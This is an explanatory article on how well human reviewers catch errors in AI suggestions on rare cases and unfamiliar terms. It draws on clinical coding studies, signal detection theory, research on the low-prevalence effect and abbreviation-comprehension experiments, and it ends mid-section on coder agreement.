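# Human review of AI outputs on rare cases and unfamiliar terms

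## What does a human reviewer do, and what makes a case rare or a term unfamiliar?

In human review of AI outputs, a model proposes a code, a diagnosis or a decision (the suggestion), and a person (the reviewer) accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply one framework for such oversight to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and note that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Most cases are ordinary, and reviewers can check them by habit. But organisations also rely on review for rare cases, such as a diagnosis that turns up twice a year, and for unfamiliar terms, such as an abbreviation that nobody in the office recognises. It is much less clear that review works for these.

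### At the coder's desk

A hospital coder turns a doctor's notes into standard codes. In Scandinavia these come from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and hospitals receive part of their funding based on them. Coding errors are common even without AI. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia*, cite a Norwegian audit of selected records from 2017 in which up to 40% of the main diagnoses for lung disease had the wrong code. Their tool, Easy-ICD, reads a passage of a discharge summary and suggests five to seven codes, from which the coder picks one, several or none.

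A coder at Seoul National University Hospital does similar work with a larger vocabulary. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, built a system that takes a short piece of clinical text and lists twenty candidate matches from SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with 368,285 active concepts. The texts are typically two words long and include "ESKD on NIPD".

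To check the suggestions for that note, the coder first reads it, along with a label for the department it came from. She has to know that ESKD is end-stage kidney disease and that NIPD is nocturnal intermittent peritoneal dialysis, a treatment in which a machine runs fluid in and out of the abdomen overnight. She then compares the note with the list. Both right concepts are on it, at ranks 1 and 5, so a coder who accepts only the top suggestion misses the other. She accepts what fits or searches the SNOMED CT browser for something better. About 21% of the concepts that the Seoul coders chose while using the system came from their own searches rather than the list.

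Most problems with unfamiliar terms occur in the second step. A coder who does not know what NIPD means can judge the suggestion only by whether it looks plausible. The Seoul system helps by expanding abbreviations and displaying the processed text, but the expansion is also a model output. NIPD can also stand for non-invasive prenatal diagnosis. If the model had chosen that meaning, the displayed text and the suggested codes would have agreed with each other, but both would have been wrong.

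### Four ways for a case to be unusual

A coder who calls a case "strange" may mean that she rarely sees such cases, that she does not know a term in it, that the note could mean two things, or that the model seems unable to handle it. These problems often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur alone.

A case is rare when its kind makes up a small share of what the reviewer sees. Acute appendicitis, for example, is rare in the notes of an eye hospital, even though every coder there knows what it is, a clear note leaves no doubt about the diagnosis, and a model trained on a digestive ward's records has processed many examples of it. Appendicitis would stop being rare if the coder moved to a surgical ward, because rarity depends on the mix of cases under review. Researchers measure rarity as prevalence, the share of items that contain the thing being looked for.

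An unfamiliar term is a word, abbreviation or name that a particular reviewer has to look up. For example, a coder in her first week at a dialysis unit may not know NIPD. The term has one meaning in that unit and may appear there every day, so a model tuned to the unit's records will have plenty of examples to learn from. The coder can find out what it means with one search.

Ambiguity lies in the text, so even a reader who knows every meaning of a term may be unable to tell which one applies. Lee and colleagues give the example of "PCI", which their system expands to percutaneous coronary intervention (the reopening of a narrowed heart artery) in cardiology notes and possibly to something else in notes from other departments. In cancer care, it can mean prophylactic cranial irradiation. If a hospital does a lot of both, the coder would know both meanings and the model would have seen both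 in thousands of notes, but the three letters alone still would not show which one the doctor meant. A department label usually would. If nothing in the record does, the coder has to ask the doctor, however skilled or careful the coder is.

Thin training data is a property of the model, so it can affect even common cases and familiar terms. For example, Easy-ICD's developers tuned it on gastroenterology notes, and it proposes only codes from ICD-10's chapter XI, which covers diseases of the digestive system. It cannot suggest the right code for a note about pneumonia, even though pneumonia is common, every coder knows the word, and the note may be perfectly clear. This example is extreme because the code is missing altogether, but a model that has only a few examples of a code to learn from is also more likely to be wrong. Thin training data should worry a hospital least when it is the only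 problem, since a coder who sees pneumonia every day will immediately notice a digestive code on the note.

Rare cases and unfamiliar terms often occur together, and the model tends to be weaker on them too. If a disease has only a handful of patients a year, its name is probably new to the coder, and the model has had few chances to learn it. The model is then more likely to need correcting when the reviewer is least prepared to correct it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes a related irony, which is that developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts, and the same experts then have to supervise them.

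Because the properties overlap so much, a study that compares "easy" with "hard" cases may have varied any of them, or something else. Chomutare and colleagues compared "complex" with "simple" notes, but they state that "complex" meant a higher word count and had nothing to do with the medical difficulty of the case. A result about long notes may also hold for rare diagnoses, but that would need a separate argument. The distinction also affects which remedies work. People miss rare targets more often even when they know exactly what the targets look like, so a glossary that explains NIPD to the new coder would do little for her colleague at the eye hospital.

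It can also be hard to decide what counts as an error. In Seoul, three professional coders who took no part in the experiment agreed on a reference answer for every note, then reviewed all the answers with a physician. Where SNOMED CT had no exact equivalent, they chose the nearest broader concept. But Lee and colleagues also mention an older comparison in which three professional coding services chose highly inconsistent concepts. When a note is ambiguous, an answer marked wrong may simply be one the panel didn't choose.

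### Misses, false alarms and the demand for evidence

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. In a miss, the reviewer does not report a target or error that is present. In a false alarm, the reviewer reports one that is not there. When the reviewer is checking suggested codes, a miss means accepting a wrong code, and a false alarm means objecting to a correct one.

How many of each occur depends on the reviewer's sensitivity and, separately, on her response criterion. Sensitivity is how well she tells wrong suggestions from correct ones. (Doctors often use the word for the share of sick patients that a test finds, which is a different quantity.) The response criterion is how much evidence she requires before she says a suggestion is wrong. The distinction comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer,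 Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

The idea is that every suggestion raises some amount of doubt. Wrong ones raise more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong codes look fine and some right codes look odd. The reviewer objects whenever her doubt passes a certain level, and that level is her criterion. If H is the share of targets she reports and F the share of non-targets she reports, then sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, written c, are

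d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the mean of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas for AI-assisted decisions. A higher c means a stricter criterion.

Suppose two hypothetical reviewers check the same 1,000 suggestions, 100 of which are wrong. Both have a sensitivity of d′ = 2, so they are equally good at telling wrong suggestions from right ones. They differ only in how doubtful they must be before they object.

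| | Lenient criterion (c = 0) | Strict criterion (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions caught, of 100 | 84 | 50 |
| Misses, of 100 | 16 | 50 |
| False alarms, of 900 | 143 | 20 |

The strict reviewer misses three times as many errors as her lenient colleague and raises about a seventh as many false alarms. She judges 930 of the 1,000 suggestions correctly and her colleague only 841, because right suggestions far outnumber wrong ones. A manager who ranked the two by percent correct, a crude score, would prefer the strict reviewer even though she lets half the errors through.

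Comparing criteria across studies requires knowing what "yes" meant in each. Benk and Miller asked people whether a given theme was present in a set of words, so a lower criterion there means that people more readily said the theme was present, whatever the model had recommended, not that they more readily objected to the model. In a study of scans, "yes" usually means that the disease is present.

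Reviewers who work with a model are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for themselves. A coder with this bias may accept a wrong code because the system proposed it, or overlook a diagnosis because the system proposed no code for it. In the terms above, the bias can look like a strict criterion for objecting, or like low sensitivity if the reviewer has stopped reading the notes.

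### What is still wrong after review

Noticing an error does not repair it. Gaube and colleagues separate monitoring, in which the overseer picks up evidence that something is wrong, from intervention, which also takes authority, expertise and an available remedy. They warn, too, that oversight can introduce new errors of its own. A little bookkeeping puts these pieces together. Let

- e be the model's error rate, the share of its suggestions that are wrong;
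- d be the detection rate, the share of those wrong suggestions that the reviewer notices;
- r be the share of noticed errors that she repairs correctly;
- o be the overcorrection rate, the share of right suggestions that she changes to something wrong.

The residual error, meaning the share of cases still wrong after review, is then

e(1 − d·r) + (1 − e)·o

The first term counts the model's errors that remain after review, either because the reviewer missed them or because she replaced one wrong answer with another. The second counts the errors she added. The detection rate d equals H when the targets are wrong suggestions, and is distinct from d′. Because d depends on both sensitivity and criterion, the two reviewers in the table have detection rates of 0.84 and 0.50 even though their d′ is the same.

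The overcorrection rate is usually lower than the false alarm rate, because a coder who doubts a correct code can look it up and leave it unchanged. If the lenient reviewer in the table changed every code she objected to, she would introduce 143 errors, more than the 100 the model made in that batch.

For example, if e = 0.10, d = 0.80, r = 0.90 and o = 0.02, the model gets 100 of 1,000 suggestions wrong. The reviewer notices 80 of these and corrects 72, which leaves 28 wrong. She also changes 18 of the 900 correct suggestions to wrong codes. After review, 46 codes are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4.6%.

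If the terms are unfamiliar and everything else stays the same, r falls to 0.50. The reviewer still notices 80 errors but repairs only 40 of them. That leaves 60 errors, and the 18 codes she spoils bring the total to 78, or 7.8%. Both batches would get the same score in a study that counted only the errors reviewers notice.

r could plausibly fall like this. Suppose the suggestion for "ESKD on NIPD" had been haemodialysis, which filters the blood through a machine. A coder who vaguely remembers that PD stands for peritoneal dialysis would rightly reject it. But she might then choose continuous ambulatory peritoneal dialysis, which patients do by hand during the day, because it is the only kind she has heard of, and the record would still be wrong.

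A list of alternatives can help with this, but only in some cases. In Seoul the top candidate was wrong for 29.9% of the notes, and in roughly three quarters of those a correct concept appeared further down the list. The coder could have corrected these errors by reading on, provided she recognised the correct concept. For 8.1% of all notes, the list contained no correct concept, and she had to search for one herself.

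The formula also implies that review lowers the error rate only when e·d·r is larger than (1 − e)·o. Suppose a model errs in 2% of cases, and a reviewer notices 80% of the errors and repairs half of those she notices. In 1,000 cases, she repairs 8 errors. If she also changes 1% of the correct suggestions to wrong ones, she adds about 10 errors, and the review makes the results slightly worse.

The four quantities are hard to estimate from published results. Lee and colleagues report that the top candidate was right for 70.1% of notes, and that after review the first concept the coders recorded was right for 86.8%. If the top candidate is treated as the suggestion, e is 0.299 and the residual error is 0.132. If the coders never spoiled a right suggestion, they must have noticed and repaired about 56% of the wrong ones. If they spoiled one right suggestion in ten, the figure rises to about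 79%. The published accuracy fits both cases, though they describe quite different reviewers. That accuracy is probably somewhat too high as well, since the coders and the reference panel worked at the same hospital under the same mapping guidance and may have shared some mistakes.

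## Why do people miss things that seldom appear?

The coder at the eye hospital knows what appendicitis is, but she may still overlook it in a note because it comes up there so seldom. People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which someone looks at a picture and says whether it contains a certain kind of object. The searchers usually work without a model, so the results apply most directly to what a reviewer overlooks in the case itself, such as a diagnosis the model left out, and less directly to a wrong code already on her screen.

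### The baggage experiments

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, gave people a simplified version of an airport screener's job. Each display showed overlapping, see-through photographs of objects on a noisy background, and people had to say whether one of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when 10% of the displays did, and 30% when 1% did.

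Lack of practice at recognising tools is unlikely to explain why people miss more of them when they are rare. People who searched 4,000 displays at 1% prevalence were shown 40 tools in all and missed 41% of them. People who were shown a similar number, 34, in the first 100 displays of a run missed only 11%.

Wolfe and colleagues also mixed targets of different frequencies. People missed 11% of the common targets, which appeared in 44% of displays, 25% of the rarer ones, which appeared in 10%, and 52% of the very rare ones, which appeared in 1%. Roughly half of all displays contained a target, which is closer to a coder's work than a long run of empty displays would be, because nearly every note contains some diagnosis. Finding many common diagnoses evidently doesn't necessarily keep a person alert to an uncommon one. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a similar pattern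 in people who looked for several targets at once, whose performance rose step by step with the prevalence of each target.

### Why the misses happen

Kunar, Rich and Wolfe name three possible causes: searchers may press the wrong button, end the search too early, or demand more evidence before they report a target. Other researchers add that people may fail to perceive a rare target even while looking at it. These causes can operate together, but they lead to different predictions.

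If people miss rare targets because they press the wrong button, they should be able to correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had twenty people look for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and gave ten of them a key that reversed their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of tools when prevalence was 50%, 19% when it was 10%, and 31% when it was 2%. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10% at the same prevalences. At 2% prevalence, they had missed 27% before their corrections, so they noticed well over half of these misses themselves just after answering.

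Slips of this kind can't explain everything. In the mixed baggage experiment, about half the displays called for a "yes", so people had little chance to form a habit of answering "no", yet they still missed half of the very rare targets. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, also let people correct any of their answers and got a different result. They showed licensed drivers a third of a second of dashboard video and asked whether it contained a hazard, such as a braking car or a pedestrian in the road. Even with corrections, the drivers missed 34.1% of hazards when 4% of clips contained one, compared with 18.0% when half of them did.

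How much slips matter probably depends on the pace of work. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas the searchers in their study took less than three seconds per display. A coder who reads a whole discharge summary is more like the radiologists, while one who clicks through hundreds of two-word notes may be more like the searchers.

Wolfe and colleagues originally suggested that people give up too early. After a long run of empty displays, they learn that looking further seldom finds anything, and they sometimes stop before they have found the tool. Consistent with this, Fleck and Mitroff found that answers leading up to a miss were on average 231 milliseconds faster than answers leading up to a hit. But according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his co-workers later forced searchers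 to respond more slowly, and this did not improve their detection of rare targets. The drivers also showed the effect, even though every clip lasted 333 milliseconds and they could not cut their viewing short.

The best-supported explanation is that people become stricter about what they report. In the basic driving experiment, misses rose from 18.2% at a prevalence of 50% to 39.7% at 4%, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The drivers' criterion c rose from 0.24 to 0.99, which is most of the way from the lenient reviewer's criterion in the earlier table to the strict reviewer's. Their sensitivity d′ did not differ significantly between the two conditions (2.31 when hazards were common and 2.53 when they were rare).

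Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern when they pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), and sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The true average shift may well be smaller, but its direction is much less doubtful.

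An unchanged d′ does not rule out a failure of perception, however. Someone who needs more evidence before a rare object registers will produce the same misses and false alarms as someone who sees it and hesitates to report it. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) used eye tracking and rapid streams of images, which end when the experimenter decides rather than when the searcher gives up, and concluded that perception does fail. Attention may matter too. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people look for a rare letter T among Ls and inserted extra trials with known targets. This reduced the effect, although people inspected no more letters and kept the same criterion. The extra trials changed where people looked by drawing their attention towards the features of the target that appeared in those trials.

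### Is it a mistake to be stricter?

Being stricter about rare things is often sensible. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for any prevalence p. If doubt follows two bell curves of equal width, and a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the criterion that keeps the total cost lowest is

c = (ln[(1 − p)/p] − ln k) / d′

When targets are as common as non-targets and both errors are equally harmful, c is zero. It rises as targets become rarer, because there are more non-targets to raise false alarms about, and falls as misses become more harmful.

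With the drivers' sensitivity of 2.53 and a prevalence of 4%, someone who only wanted to be right as often as possible would set the criterion, c, at about 1.26 and miss half the hazards. The drivers' criterion was 0.99, so they reported hazards more readily than that. Their criterion would have been about ideal if a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm, but on a real road a miss is surely worse than that. If a miss were fifty times as bad as a false alarm, c should be about −0.3. Drivers would then miss only about 6% of hazards but raise a false alarm on about one safe clip in six.

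A reviewer is in the same position if an overlooked diagnosis harms a patient and a false alarm takes two minutes to check in the notes. Telling people about the problem doesn't seem to fix it. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half the drivers in one experiment that people often miss rare events and asked them to look out for rare hazards. The warning made no significant difference. Across both groups, drivers missed 36.6% of hazards at a prevalence of 10% and 56.9% at 1%. Each person saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so the 56.9% figure is rough.

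### Things rarer than one in a thousand

Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled used low prevalences of 2% to 5%. Many real targets are much rarer, and a laboratory would need an enormous number of trials to study them. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, instead used data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game whose players had produced millions of trials by searching simulated X-rays of luggage for forbidden items.

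The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92). On such a curve, every tenfold drop in frequency, such as from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

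The frequency of a broad category can be misleading, because each kind of case within it may be much rarer. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show one particular sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue. Similarly, a reviewer of AI outputs who looks for "anything unusual" is looking for many kinds of unusual thing, each much rarer than the category as a whole.

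Smithsonian Magazine notes that Mitroff and Biggs's study of the game did not test professional screeners. The study also compared different objects that appeared at different rates, so some of the rare items may have been harder to spot regardless of how often they appeared. Wolfe and colleagues varied the rate itself. The laboratory results make it likely that rarity explains much of the miss rate in the game, but they don't show that a professional would miss 73% of such items.

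### Radiologists and email readers

Training could protect people from the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this on radiologists at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary screening work under invented names. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last case was inserted, six of the fourteen radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where the prevalence was 50% and they knew it was a study.

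The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in a later laboratory session. Most of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic must have been visible, because all six radiologists in the laboratory session found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight.

The set of mammograms deliberately included some difficult cases, among them scans on which a radiologist had first overlooked the cancer, so the 30% is not the hospital's normal miss rate. According to WBUR (2011), Wolfe stressed that the difference between the two rates was what mattered. The mammograms also carried marks from computer-aided detection software, so the radiologists had some help.

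The difference is harder to interpret than in a laboratory study, because the two readings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation can't be the reason, since the radiologists had more cause to be careful when they believed real patients were waiting. But prevalence also explains the error rates less well than it does in the driving study. The false alarm rates were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. If each setting is treated as a single observer, the criterion was stricter in the clinic (c of about 0.16, against −0.28), but sensitivity was also lower, at about 1.4 against 1.8. Prevalence alone should leave sensitivity roughly unchanged. Something else about the clinic may have contributed, although 50 healthy cases are too few to measure this well.

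A 2003 experiment by Gur and colleagues, which seems to conflict with these findings, used a measure of accuracy that does not change when a reader becomes stricter. Fleck and Mitroff cite the experiment as evidence that prevalence has no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detect disease. The measure was the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of targets reported against the share of false alarms as the criterion goes from strict to lenient, so a reader who becomes stricter only moves to a different point on the same curve. The two reviewers in the earlier table, for example, would both have an area of 0.92, despite their very different miss rates.

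The 2003 result is therefore compatible with a rise in misses. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the data from that study's 14 readers to test whether prevalence had affected their confidence ratings. Evans and colleagues report that the ratings did change, in a way that fits a shift in criterion. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 radiologists read the same chest images twice. They were given a different figure for the number of abnormal images each time, although half were always abnormal. ROC analysis again showed no significant effect, but this does not rule out a rise in misses either.

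Expertise doesn't seem to offer much protection elsewhere either. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the criterion shift between professionals and novices. They also describe experiments by Lyu and co-workers on spotting blast cells, immature blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. Both experts and novices became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts were rare and participants received feedback.

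All these tasks involve pictures, and a coder works mainly with text. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested something closer to a coder's work by varying how often an email carried a cyberattack. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they arrived at a rate of 1%, and accuracy declined logarithmically as attacks became rarer, much as detection did in the scanner game. Software that filters out most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer, so the person reading the email is more likely to miss them, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox".

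This makes it plausible that people also miss rare things in text, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a coder. A rare diagnosis may be harder to notice than a suspicious email, because it may be one ordinary-looking phrase in a long note, while an email can look suspicious because of its sender or an attachment. But a coder has to read the note anyway, whereas nobody has to read an attachment's file name with the same care.

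### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In experiments that Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people sorted coloured patches into blue and purple. As blue patches became scarcer, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. This is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as its examples become rare. If a reviewer has to flag rude replies drafted by a customer-service model and the model becomes more polite, she might start to flag drafts she would have passed a month earlier, and so raise more false alarms.

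Which effect appears depends largely on feedback. When people get feedback after every answer, they keep learning that "no" was right, so they come to expect "no" and need stronger evidence to say "yes". Without feedback, they know only that they have said "no" many times in a row, and may suspect they are overlooking something. Kosovicheva and colleagues varied the feedback in their driving task, with a new group of 16 drivers in each experiment.

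| Feedback after each clip | Hazards missed at 50% prevalence | Hazards missed at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, every time | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% |

Without feedback on each clip, the low-prevalence effect nearly disappeared, and the remaining difference was not significant. But the drivers didn't broaden their idea of a hazard either. Caruso and colleagues describe the same outcome for blast cells, where feedback made people stricter when the cells were rare, and without feedback their criterion stayed about the same.

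Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, did find a change in the other direction. He had people search for a T among Ls, with a target in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. At the lower prevalence, the 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner on empty displays. The 98 without feedback showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms at the lower prevalence. Cox also co-wrote the 2026 meta-analysis, which found that the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger when people received feedback on every trial than when they received none. A target prevalence of 20% is high compared with cancer screening, so the increase in false alarms may be smaller when targets are really rare.

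Searchers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment missed 31% of the rarest tools even though they got no feedback. Most of those misses seem to have been slips of the hand, and a habit of pressing "no" can form whether or not anyone confirms the answers. If that is right, feedback mainly affects how much evidence people demand, and slips can raise the miss rate without it.

Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in workplaces where people seldom learn at once whether they were right. The mammography study is a reason not to rely on this conclusion. Nobody told the radiologists which inserted cancers they had missed, yet they still missed far more in the clinic than in the laboratory. They had between 5 and 30 years' experience of breast imaging, which is ample time to learn that almost every mammogram is normal. An experienced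 coder may likewise know how rare a diagnosis is and need strong evidence before recording it, even without feedback. A newcomer with a vague instruction and no feedback seems more likely to drift towards flagging too much.

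## How well do reviewers check terms they do not know?

The low-prevalence effect concerns things that people would recognise if they noticed them. A coder can notice an unfamiliar term and still not know whether the suggested code is right. She can look the term up, but she can also finish the check without doing so, because every step has a shortcut that often leads to the right answer.

### Checking "ESKD on NIPD"

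The coder first has to expand the abbreviations. The Seoul system has already done this for her, so she could take a shortcut and accept an expansion because it sounds right. Clinicians use NIPD for both a type of dialysis, described in *Selection of modalities, prescription, and technical issues in children on peritoneal dialysis*, and prenatal diagnosis, described by Hanson, Paternoster and colleagues (2023) in *Non-invasive prenatal diagnosis (NIPD)*. The coders in Seoul saw each note on its own, with only a department and a category, which for this note was "test". That category favours the wrong reading, prenatal diagnosis, because dialysis is a treatment rather than a test. ESKD supports the dialysis reading, because dialysis is a standard treatment for end-stage kidney disease, but the coder has to know that or find it out.

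Next she looks for candidate concepts, which she can do by matching the wording. The Seoul interface makes this easy by highlighting exact matches. Matching also works fairly well for common terms. Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Thai User Interface Terminology*, matched terms from a Thai hospital's notes to SNOMED CT. Of 1,140 entries in English, 656 (58%) had the same wording as a SNOMED CT description, apart from small variations. But they included only terms that doctors used often, and they gave the people doing the matching five examples of each term in use, so the figure is weak evidence about a rare abbreviation in a two-word note.

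A correct code can also look wrong to a reviewer who checks it by matching the wording. Lau, Bird and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, found that SNOMED CT displays the concept for sunburn as "solar erythema" and the one for nephrogenic diabetes insipidus as "arginine vasopressin resistance", with no word in common in either pair.

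The coder then has to compare definitions. Nightly intermittent dialysis leaves the abdomen dry during the day, unlike regimens that keep fluid there around the clock. A coder who knows only that PD means peritoneal dialysis has no reason to look for that difference. She may skip the comparison and take the top candidate, which in Seoul was usually right.

Finally, she decides what to record. Lee and colleagues told the coders to select every concept that applied, and the interface had room for six. A coder who understands ESKD but not NIPD can record the kidney disease and leave out the dialysis. This omission is easy to overlook in the results, because the study's main measure counts a note as correct if the first concept recorded is any of the right ones. This note would count as correct with only the kidney disease recorded.

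### How well people decipher abbreviations

Several studies have tested the first step without a model's suggestion to check. Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues (2022), in *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system*, gave people 30 short passages that clinicians had written for the study, each with at least three abbreviations. They told people to leave alone any abbreviation they were not reasonably confident about. One group of laypeople could use Google, but the medical students and doctors could not, which was meant to imitate work under time pressure. The table's last column is the difference between the other two.

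| Group (three people in each) | Abbreviations expanded | Expanded correctly | Expanded wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 34.9% | 28.6% | 6.3% |
| Laypeople with Google | 82.9% | 74.5% | 8.4% |
| Medical students | 91.3% | 88.7% | 2.6% |
| Internal medicine physicians | 92.4% | 88.7% | 3.7% |

Access to Google helped a great deal, mainly because people attempted far more abbreviations. It did not reduce the share they got wrong, and about one in ten of the expansions they attempted with it was incorrect. With three people in each group, the difference between 6.3% and 8.4% means little. Still, a wrong expansion may do more harm than a blank, because a blank shows the next reader that something is missing. The doctors knew more than their score suggests, because they did not expand some everyday abbreviations such as "cm".

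Medical training doesn't make all medical terms familiar. Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman (2026), in *No BLT*, review a series of tests in which no participant identified every acronym. When Sherriff and co-workers gave different specialists the same acronyms from five fields, oncologists got 71.6% right and paediatricians 55.4%. Sinha and co-workers used 30 acronyms from surgical notes, and first-year doctors got 57% right, nurses 30% and dietitians 21%. These groups differ in more than their familiarity with the terms, but a gap this large should worry a hospital that assigns notes to whichever coder is free.

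A term can also be common in one place and unfamiliar to readers elsewhere. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* cites a 2015 study of the six abbreviations that a Sydney hospital used most in its discharge letters. Up to 47% of local general practitioners misinterpreted the abbreviations, even in context. A reviewer who checks work from several hospitals is in a similar position.

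Rare abbreviations are harder still. *Diagnosis decoded*, which analysed German discharge summaries, reports that they are often specific to one speciality, one hospital or even one physician. A web search may not help with these. Harshe et al. asked colleagues on three hospital ethics committees to collect unfamiliar acronyms, and the resulting list gave the meanings of "WOALS" and "AVCOOBTC" as unknown.

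Looking terms up also takes time, which gives people a reason not to do it. Harshe and colleagues cite a finding by Zetner and co-workers that deciphering an acronym takes an extra 12 to 84.5 seconds. With the model's help, the Seoul coders spent an average of 32 seconds on an entire note, so one difficult abbreviation could take longer than an ordinary check. Some clinicians skip acronyms they don't understand, and others guess. One patient's record listed cerebral palsy for four years because someone had misread "CP", which stood for cleft palate.

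A model can make the same kind of mistake. Harshe and colleagues describe an AI scribe that turned "BBL", a light treatment for facial skin, into "Brazilian Butt Lift". But models can also be better at expanding abbreviations than the people who check them. Rajkomar and colleagues' model expanded 97.6% of the abbreviations in the 30 passages correctly, and on one set of hospital records its accuracy did not depend on how rare an abbreviation was. The researchers built that test by replacing full phrases with abbreviations from their own dictionary, so it could not include a physician's private shorthand. If a model handles standard abbreviations well, most of the errors left for the reviewer may be in abbreviations that she can't look up either.

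Readers do not always understand an abbreviation, even when it is expanded correctly. *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension* reports that patients understood 62% of ten common abbreviations as written and 95% when the researchers spelled them out. But many patients did not understand terms such as "myocardial infarction" even when they were spelled out. A new coder may likewise learn what NIPD stands for and still not know which candidate to choose.

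### The Seoul experiment

Lee and colleagues' study comes closest to the whole task. It used 2,261 notes, in Korean, English or a mixture, in which doctors explained why a patient's case was complex. Three health information managers (Mappers A, B and C) coded all the notes twice. In September 2024 they used only the SNOMED CT browser. In February 2025, after a break of about four months, they coded with the model's twenty candidates in view.

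| | Coders alone | Model alone | Coders with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept correct | 83.7% | 70.1% | 86.8% |
| A correct concept among the first five | 86.9% | 87.4% | 90.0% |
| Minutes per note | 1.57 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Agreement between coders, notes with one concept | 0.969 | – | 0.836 |
| Agreement between coders, notes with several concepts | 0.862 | – | 0.450 |

The model's help raised first-choice accuracy by 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.2). Mapper B gained the most, from 85.2% to 90.7%, while Mapper A improved only from 82.6% to 83.9%. Time per note fell by more than half, even including the roughly 11 seconds the model took to process each one.

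The coders do not seem to have accepted whatever the model proposed. Their results are consistent with using good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. For notes about medication, coders working alone had a correct concept among their first five choices 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the model. With the model's help they scored 93.1%, so its weaker suggestions did not noticeably lower their score. For notes about medical history, the model scored 86.9% and coders working alone scored 79.4%, while coders with the model's help scored 91.5%.

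But the coders also left out many correct concepts. In notes with several concepts, the model's first five suggestions contained 59.6% of the right concepts on average. The coders' first five choices, made with those suggestions on the screen, contained only 49.5%, so they must have passed over some correct concepts near the top of the list. They may not have recognised them, or they may have thought one or two concepts were enough. Mapper C recorded 3,723 concepts, compared with about 2,600 for each of the others, and found more of the right ones, which suggests that some omissions reflected differences in thoroughness rather than knowledge. The coders already had this habit before they used the model, since they had found only 45.3% of the right concepts in these notes when they worked alone.

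### Why did the coders agree less?

The drop in agreement is harder to interpret than the gain in accuracy. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index. If X and Y are the sets of concepts that two coders chose for the same note, the index is

J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

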